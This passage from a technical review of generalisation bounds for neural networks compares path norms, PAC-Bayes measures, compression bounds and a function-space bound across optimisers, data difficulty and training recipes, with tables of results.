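where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of all weights, σ is the size of the random noise added to them, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Zhang and Louis calculated it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed clearly and fell at different rates as n grew, but the three curves of the measure nearly coincided with either optimiser.

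They also changed the difficulty of a task by rearranging pixels. On 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, they either applied one fixed rearrangement to all the images, which disrupts the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on, or scrambled each image independently, which leaves nothing to learn. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Its last column is a bound that does not use the trained weights.

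| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure | Function-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 0.022 | 2,980 | 15.4 | 0.101 |
| Original | Adam | 0.016 | 0.173 | 4.5 | 0.101 |
| Same rearrangement | SGD | 0.060 | 3,375 | 13.5 | 0.170 |
| Same rearrangement | Adam | 0.046 | 0.016 | 4.1 | 0.170 |
| Independent scrambling | SGD | 0.460 | 117 | 13.8 | 0.504 |
| Independent scrambling | Adam | 0.437 | 0.081 | 4.2 | 0.504 |

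On the original images, switching the optimiser changed the path norm by a factor of 17,000 but the test error by less than one percentage point. Scrambling the images raised the test error to nearly 50% but lowered both the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure.

Compression bounds are small enough to give a meaningful guarantee, but Zhang and Louis found other problems with those of Lotfi and colleagues. Most of the bound on the true error came from the compressed network's training error, which rose towards its test error as the number of training examples, n, increased. The description length hardly changed with n on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The guarantee still holds, and a constant length divided by n still shrinks. But the bound mostly measures how much accuracy the compression loses, and does little to explain why the original network, which fits its training data, does well on new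 data.

### Counting functions instead of weights

The function-space bound in the table comes from Valle-Pérez and Louis. Suppose one draws a network's weights at random, and let P be the probability that the resulting function labels all n training examples correctly. For two classes, consider a function drawn at random from those that fit. With high probability, its true error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + a constant for unlucky draws)/(n − 1)

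If the labels are coin flips, P is about 2^−n and the bound is close to 0.5, the error rate of guessing, which matches the 0.504 for scrambled images. The 0.101 for the original images corresponds to a P of roughly e^−1,050, compared with e^−6,931 for coin flips. Random networks are therefore far more likely to produce the true labels of the digits than an arbitrary labelling, so the bound guarantees a lower error for the true labels.

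In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, Valle-Pérez and Louis found that the bound was non-vacuous and tracked data difficulty, training set size and differences between architectures, such as the choice between average and max-pooling.

The method is stable partly because it ignores feature learning and the details of training. To estimate P, it replaces the network with its infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process, in which the architecture fixes the features of the input. Finite networks can learn new features during training, and for some data sets this strongly affects how fast the error falls with n. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this limitation. The guarantee also covers a randomly drawn function instead of the trained network. The bound gives the same value to any two networks with the same architecture and training data, whatever their optimiser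 or learning rate, so it could not rank them even if one generalised much better.

### Whether a bound has to be stable

A bound can vary widely between training recipes and still be valid, as long as it stays above the generalisation gap. Zhang and Louis use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably, which hides this point. Their results do count against using the norm to explain generalisation. If two networks have almost the same error but their path norms differ 17,000-fold, something other than a small path norm must keep the error low in the network with the larger norm.

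One could also object that a measure ought to respond to the optimiser, because optimisers change what a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, provided that the predictions also change. Even small differences can be systematic. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared language models trained with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser, from the same starting weights and on the same text. After 10,000 steps, their losses on held-out text differed by about 0.07 across validation batches. A measure that ignored the optimiser would miss this difference.

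### Networks pooled from several recipes

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested whether norms still predict generalisation when networks are trained with different recipes. They paired each norm with a sharpness measure and compared networks two at a time, where one had the lower value on both. They counted how often that network nevertheless had the larger generalisation gap, which should happen about half the time if the measures carry no information about the gap.

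Sharpness throughout the table is the average rise in training loss when random noise is added to each weight in proportion to its size. Cheng and colleagues took roots of the path norm and the product of spectral norms to reduce the effect of depth. Their function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average score, so changing the weights without changing the function does not affect it.

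| Norm | ResNet-18 trained with SGD | Four architectures pooled | Architectures and optimisers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Parameter norm | 3.0% | 29.9% | 27.0% |
| Path norm | 8.6% | 36.8% | 25.8% |
| Spectral norms | 14.0% | 28.2% | 19.6% |

Within a single recipe, even the parameter norm worked well. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps layer scales balanced, so the size of the weights more closely reflects the function the network computes. Pooling networks from different recipes removed much of this advantage.

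The function norm may have succeeded partly because it tracks overconfidence instead of mistakes. Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in cross-entropy, which can grow while the error falls, as it did in the long CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues. The function norm also failed for WideResNet, another image classifier, when the network was trained without normalisation layers, where 31% of the comparisons came out wrong.

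On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Nakai and colleagues found that many measures, including ones not based on norms, ranked networks no better than chance when only the learning rate differed. More of the measures were reliable when only the weight decay differed.
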